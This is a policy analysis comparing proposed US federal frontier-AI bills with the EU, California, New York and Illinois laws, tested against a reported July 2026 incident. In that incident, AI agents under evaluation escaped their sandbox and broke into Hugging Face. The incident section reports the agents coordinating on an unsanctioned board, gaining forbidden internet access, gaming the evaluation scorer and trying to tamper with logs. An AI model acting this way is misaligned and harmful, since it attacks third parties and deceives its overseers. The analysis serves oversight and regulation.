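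In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal duties for AI developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require licensed outside auditors to examine each large developer twice a year. The preemption would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

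Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a federal floor, which states could exceed, instead of a ceiling. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act, which one of them called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

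| Proposal | Duties on developers | Who enforces it | State law | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | No federal regulator | Barred | Ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Justice Department, by suing states; broadband grant officials | Remains in force unless a court rules against it | None, but a president can revoke it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in; a Commerce Department centre licenses auditors | Ceiling on rules for developing models | Three years for both the ceiling and the audits |
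| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, safety frameworks and outside audits | Commerce Department, US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Ceiling on three subjects | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Broader incident reports, plus disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | Awaits bill text | Floor | Awaits bill text |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and outside review | Civil penalties and emergency federal powers; the announcement names no agency | Floor | The announcement gives none |

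### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals to reach Congress as a formal bill. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
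| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year; report the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Submit to continuing review by an independent verifier, a private body with a government licence |

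The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress would therefore leave much of the choice about how much danger to accept to private verifiers, although the Under Secretary would license them and approve their methods. Elected members should make that choice, and they could at least state the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept.

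The penalty for breaking most of these duties is up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional. A developer that earned $50 million a day from its model could lose $2.25 billion over 45 days before a judge reviewed the evidence.

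The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

The ceiling in Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules during that year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wanted state laws to survive until their federal replacements were ready.

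The ban on state incident rules also covers more companies than the federal duty does. The federal duty applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, while the ban refers to incidents involving "an AI model". A state might therefore be unable to demand a report from a smaller developer that has no federal duty to report. A court could avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which mentions only frontier AI, but Congress could fix the problem with a one-word amendment.

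### The case for one rulebook

The technology industry usually argues for uniform rules on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by the end of 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption, and it covers every kind of state AI law.

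Frontier laws apply to only a few rich companies. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If all fifty states passed frontier laws and each law cost such a developer $2 million a year, the total would be $100 million, or about 3% of that minimum. Filing fifty versions of the same form would be wasteful, but Congress could require a common form without banning stricter state duties.

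Conflicting state duties are a better argument for national rules. Keith reports an example from Matt Schruers, the trade group's chief executive, who says some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that could verify them. Different reporting deadlines don't conflict this way, because a developer can meet them all by meeting the shortest. But suppose one state required developers to publish a test that another required them to keep secret. A federal floor would not resolve the conflict if both state rules were stricter than the federal one. Congress would have to say which rule prevails, or let a federal official grant an exemption where nobody could obey both.

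National security is the strongest argument for a single system. A report on stolen model weights may reveal how a company's defences failed, and each office that keeps a copy gives spies another target. States also lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. Representative Josh Gottheimer similarly says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These are good reasons to send sensitive reports to one federal office and have it test for weapons capabilities, but they give little reason to stop a state from making a company publish its safety framework.

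### The case for leaving room for states

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act shows how Congress can build on state laws. It repeats most of California's definition of a serious incident but improves it by counting thefts of model weights even when no one is killed or injured. State experiments can show whether developers file useful reports and what audits cost, but not which law best prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare to compare.

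States have also moved faster than Congress. California and New York passed frontier laws in 2025, and Illinois followed with a bill in 2026, while Congress was still circulating drafts. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

States can also act when federal officials won't. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general who opt in receive incident reports and sue developers for violations. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. An administration friendly to a developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the states continue unless a judge found the federal settlement adequate.

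On balance, a national floor that states may exceed seems right for reporting, audits and publication, because a stricter state rule has little effect on people outside the state other than protecting them. A national ceiling that states may not exceed is easier to justify for caps on development and lasting shutdown orders, because one state would be deciding for the country. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does nearly the opposite. Its list of subjects that states may not regulate includes reports and audits but not caps or shutdowns, so California might lose its incident rules but keep its proposed emergency power, unless a court found that the power obstructed the federal scheme.

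### What a sunset clause changes

A sunset clause changes which side needs to win a vote, because the law lapses if the legislature does nothing. In a bill that combines duties with a ceiling, much depends on what expires:

| What expires after three years | What happens if Congress then does nothing |
|---|---|
| Only the ceiling | Federal duties continue, and states can add to them |
| Only the duties | No federal duty remains, and states can't impose one |
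| Both | Federal duties end, and states can act again |
| Neither | Federal duties continue, and states can't add to them |

Letting only the ceiling on state rules expire is the best of these options for the public. Developers would get a period of uniform rules and would have to offer Congress something in return for extending it. The June draft instead ended both the ceiling and its audit requirement after three years. Audits took place twice a year and could start as late as a year after enactment, so a developer might face only four before the requirement lapsed.

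The wording of the ceiling also affects how soon state laws could take effect after it ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, states may not "adopt or enforce" the forbidden rules. If Congress added an expiry date to that clause, states could not even pass such a law until that date. A ban on enforcement alone would let them pass one in advance, to take effect when the ceiling ended.

### Congress after the midterms

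When the new Congress meets in January 2027, members will have to reintroduce any bill that the current one hasn't passed. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The party hasn't settled which committees will write AI law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

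The dispute affects who would regulate developers, because rival bills sit with different committees and give power to different departments:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, before the Homeland Security Committee, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, its sponsor and the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject any bill that makes federal standards a ceiling.
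- Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
- Anthropic's draft, which no member has introduced, would rely on the Commerce Department and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts.

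A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than any of these by permanently banning "superintelligent" AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on 30 November but proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

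Preemption may decide whether any of these bills becomes law. Trahan may go ahead with her floor without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Four Republican senators would be enough to end debate on her bill. But the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place is unlikely to satisfy it. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even a united Democratic party would therefore need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. If supporters can't get those votes, they may have to offer the president a temporary ceiling on state rules in return for his signature, or leave the states to keep regulating alone.

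## A worked comparison of laws in force, using the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

While Congress debates federal bills, frontier developers already face four enacted laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This section uses that incident to examine what each law would do in practice.

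The three state laws are similar. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the revision, which aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the first week of July. It follows the other two laws but is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

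### The laws side by side

The California column below follows the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), and the New York column follows the revised act in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones, as in California |
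| Who writes the details | The European Commission, partly through a code of practice | The legislature, and each developer in its own safety framework | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and each developer | The legislature, each developer, and auditors who apply professional standards |
| Who enforces | The Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general; the office handles missing disclosure statements | The attorney general |
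| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
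| Role of courts | Can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | Decide the attorney general's suits and employees' retaliation claims | Decide the attorney general's suits; the act creates no private right to sue | Decide the attorney general's claims |
| Start date | Duties: August 2025. Fines and orders: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

### How the laws divide the six decisions

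The three state legislatures required developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but left its contents largely to the companies. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards. A developer must describe how it decides that a model is too dangerous, and can be liable for departing from that description. It can lower its own standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The EU act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks as well as describe how they do it. But no legislature in this group stated how much risk is acceptable.

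New York delegates more of the details than the other states do. Its office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, including what a company must disclose after an incident. For example, both California and New York require developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the other schedule and notifies the state, whereas in New York the office has to agree to it.

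The state attorneys general need a court to impose the main penalties on a company. The European Commission can impose a fine itself, and the company can then appeal.

None of the four laws sets up compensation for victims. California's and New York's leave existing remedies in place, so a company could bring an ordinary tort claim if an AI agent damaged its systems. It could also try to sue under the federal computer-crime statute, which allows some civil suits but mostly concerns intentional intrusions. The company would then have to explain whose intention counts when no human chose the target.

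On the last word, California and New York both added severability clauses in case a court strikes down part of the law.

New York copied California's provision for accepting an equivalent federal reporting standard, but it still requires developers to send the state a copy of every report they file with federal authorities under that provision. New York's officials would therefore have a serious report even if a federal office ignored it.

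### The incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents it was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, starting on 11 July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. By Greenblatt's count, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

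### Which laws applied in July

Only the EU and Californian laws had taken effect by 11 July. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, whether or not the company releases it. The law therefore covered the unreleased research model behind most of the intrusion if OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

The EU act fit the incident less well. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face, so the reporting duty may have applied to that model if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU. Even then, the Commission could not fine a developer until 2 August. It might be able to punish a failure that continued past that date, but probably not one that ended in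 July.

California's law covered the model but gave officials few powers. The EU's powers were much stronger, but they barely applied to the model and had not yet taken effect.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and public accounts of the intrusion describe none of these. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine its three conditions:

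- *The model used deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring.* The agents bypassed restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was not part of the plan.
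- *It showed materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest to satisfy, because the damage fell far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the duty to report arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text supports Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading, since it excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deception.

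California's officials also thought that OpenAI had no duty to report. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Evidence that came out later in the month makes that view harder to defend. According to Greenblatt, the agents worked for days on tricking the evaluation's scorer and tried to tamper with logs, which looks a lot like deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed, so it would struggle to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. A judge could still decide either way, and a company's staff can't be expected to settle such a close legal question in 15 days.

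State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 probably would have been easier to apply. It covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, and it did not require deception. But it required the event to have increased the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers could have had much the same argument about the third condition.

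California would also have learned very little from a compulsory report. The state's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had published most of this by 21 July. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed instead, such as how secure the test environment was, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. From January 2027, New York's office will be able to ask for such details. It might also try to require reports of near misses under its broader power to seek safety information, though a developer could object that only the legislature may redefine a critical safety incident.

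### When the clock would have started

If a court decided that the incident was reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The table applies each law's deadline to three possible discovery dates, the first being 26 May.

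| If discovery was on | California (15 days) | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | EU code (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when an agent reached the internet | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| 19 July, when the alert came | 3 August | 22 July | 24 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

If the deadlines ran from July, OpenAI's public statement came before all of them, including those in the two laws that weren't yet in force. If they ran from May, they had all passed at least a month before the agents entered Hugging Face.

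The wording on discovery could decide which row applies. In California, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, it can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains for the Illinois law. The reasonable-belief test is better because a company gains less by putting off its conclusions. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge does, a company gets more time to report when its engineers fail to pass on a warning.

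A report in May would have been more useful than a later one, because by 20 July Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down. But SB 53 would probably not have required a report in May, because the law usually requires one only after death, injury or catastrophic damage. Reuters has since tied OpenAI to another incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

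### Who could have ordered a halt

No official had clear power to stop the evaluation. California's SB 53 provides only for penalties, and Latham & Watkins describes Illinois's law as also enforced only through penalties.

New York's law requires large developers to register, but not to obtain a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which must name its main owners and contacts. The office cannot refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for having no statement is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

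Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses. These powers would help with a dangerous product but not with a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

Under a voluntary arrangement set up by an executive order of June 2026, federal officials could ask developers, but not require them, to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly authorises no compulsory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI was not preparing to release its research model, so the arrangement would not have covered the July evaluation even if the company had cooperated fully.

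### The largest possible fine

No authority has found that OpenAI broke any of these laws. Suppose a large developer failed to report an incident, departed from its own safety framework and did not send a required summary of internal risks. California could seek $3 million for these three violations. If their laws had been in force, New York and Illinois could each have sought $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million), bringing the total for the three states to $17 million.

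The California and New York laws don't specify whether a company that leaves an incident unreported for 30 days has committed one violation or 30, so courts might count the violations differently.

OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put it at more than $40 billion, and in late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Annualised figures project recent sales over a whole year, so for a growing company they exceed what it earned in the past twelve months.

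| Annual revenue assumed | Time needed to earn $1 million | $17 million as a share of revenue | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 0.085% | $600 million |
| $40 billion | 13 minutes | 0.043% | $1.2 billion |
| $70 billion | 8 minutes | 0.024% | $2.1 billion |

The highest revenue estimate is three and a half times the lowest, but the state fines are tiny relative to all three. The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue at any of them. In practice it would be less for a company growing this fast, because the Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year. A $600 million fine, based on a $20 billion year, would be only about three days' revenue for a company now earning $70 billion a year.

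A $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company file a routine form, because filing costs much less than that, but it is too small when the company has something to hide. If a report led to an investigation that delayed a product by one day, it would cost a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue about $110 million. If the state had a 50% chance of discovering the omission, the fine would have to exceed $220 million to make reporting cheaper. The EU's maximum fine is higher than that, but the states' maximums are not.

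Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure to report incidents. They have the same reporting duty in California and New York, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue could ignore the reporting deadline without risking a fine under either act.

### Who acted, and who could compel

Hugging Face, the victim, acted first, stopping the intrusion and announcing it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then began shutting down the evaluations, told Hugging Face, locked away the research model's weights and delayed some training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026)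 reports that in September OpenAI stopped training its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed US government websites. These pauses did restrain OpenAI, but the company chose when they began and will decide when they end.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Power to compel OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach | None, except by suing |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI | Stopped evaluations and disclosed its role | Controlled the models |
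| 10 August | California Assembly committee | Questioned state officials | Could seek a subpoena |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research staff | Published an outside investigation | None |
| By mid-September | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation | Could demand documents and sue |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry | Needed a committee subpoena |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord | None |
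| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an industry-wide inquiry | Could demand documents and sue |

The most detailed evidence came from Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited to its premises for a total of six days. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but nobody has published an equally independent account of what managers knew in May. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records by then, with little success.

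The European Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Before then, OpenAI could decline any request without risking a fine. Since then, a false or missing answer can lead to the same maximum fine, 3%, as a breach of the act's main duties. That makes the EU the authority best placed to get answers, at least about models on its market.

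In the United States, the Senate inquiry concerned the breach directly, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident can't have caused that inquiry.

The White House accord came eleven weeks after the intrusion. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but it might have some indirect legal force because SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic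 risk. California's attorney general could sue a company that falsely announced it had appointed the promised auditor, but not one that ignored the accord and said nothing.

The sponsors of the state laws also asked for promises. On 4 September Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech called on the leading companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 about a month after the incident. OpenAI had previously fought the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. The request may be sincere, but a company that has already tightened its own controls also benefits when a law makes its competitors pay for the same measures.

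Courts became involved last, when state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October and non-profit groups filed a suit in November. None of these suits depends on the reporting duties in SB 53, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of them.

### Faults to look for in a new bill

A reader can find most of these weaknesses in a new bill without technical knowledge. The easiest place to start is the effective dates, which are usually at the end. Duties and the power to enforce them may begin on different days, as in the EU, and an important duty may start later than the rest, as in Illinois, where developers won't need an outside audit until 2028. For each duty, the useful date is the first one on which an official could punish a company for breaking it.

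The next thing to check is how the law defines a reportable incident. A definition with phrases such as "resulting in death" or "causing bodily injury" excludes near misses. If the definition joins several conditions with "and", a company can avoid reporting by disputing any one of them. Testing the definition against a real event helps, and the July intrusion is a good choice. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 federal draft drops the requirement of actual harm but also leaves out models that deceive their developers.

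The wording that starts the reporting clock matters as much as the number of hours. If the clock starts when a company "determines" that an incident has occurred, the company can delay reporting by not reaching a conclusion. Starting it when the company "has reasonable grounds to believe" that one has occurred prevents this. A careful bill would also treat what safety and security staff know as the company's knowledge.

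Some bills apply only to models that a company "deploys", "releases" or "places on the market". Under that wording, a developer has no duties when it runs even its most dangerous model internally, and the July agents were running internally. A bill that requires developers to report risk assessments but not to carry them out has a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

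Dividing the maximum penalty by the revenue of the largest company the bill covers shows how large the penalty is for that company. A percentage of revenue keeps up with a growing company better than a fixed sum does. Penalties that accumulate daily also help, but only if the daily amount is large. New York's $1,000 a day would take almost three years to reach $1 million. The penalty clause should cover everyone the duty applies to, including smaller developers.

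Finally, readers can check a bill for the powers that officials would need during an emergency. Words such as "suspend", "restrict" and "withdraw" indicate a power to halt a model, and the bill should specify who may use that power and whether it covers internal models. Officials also need the power to demand records and question staff. If the bill only lets them receive a report, they will know only what the company chose to include.
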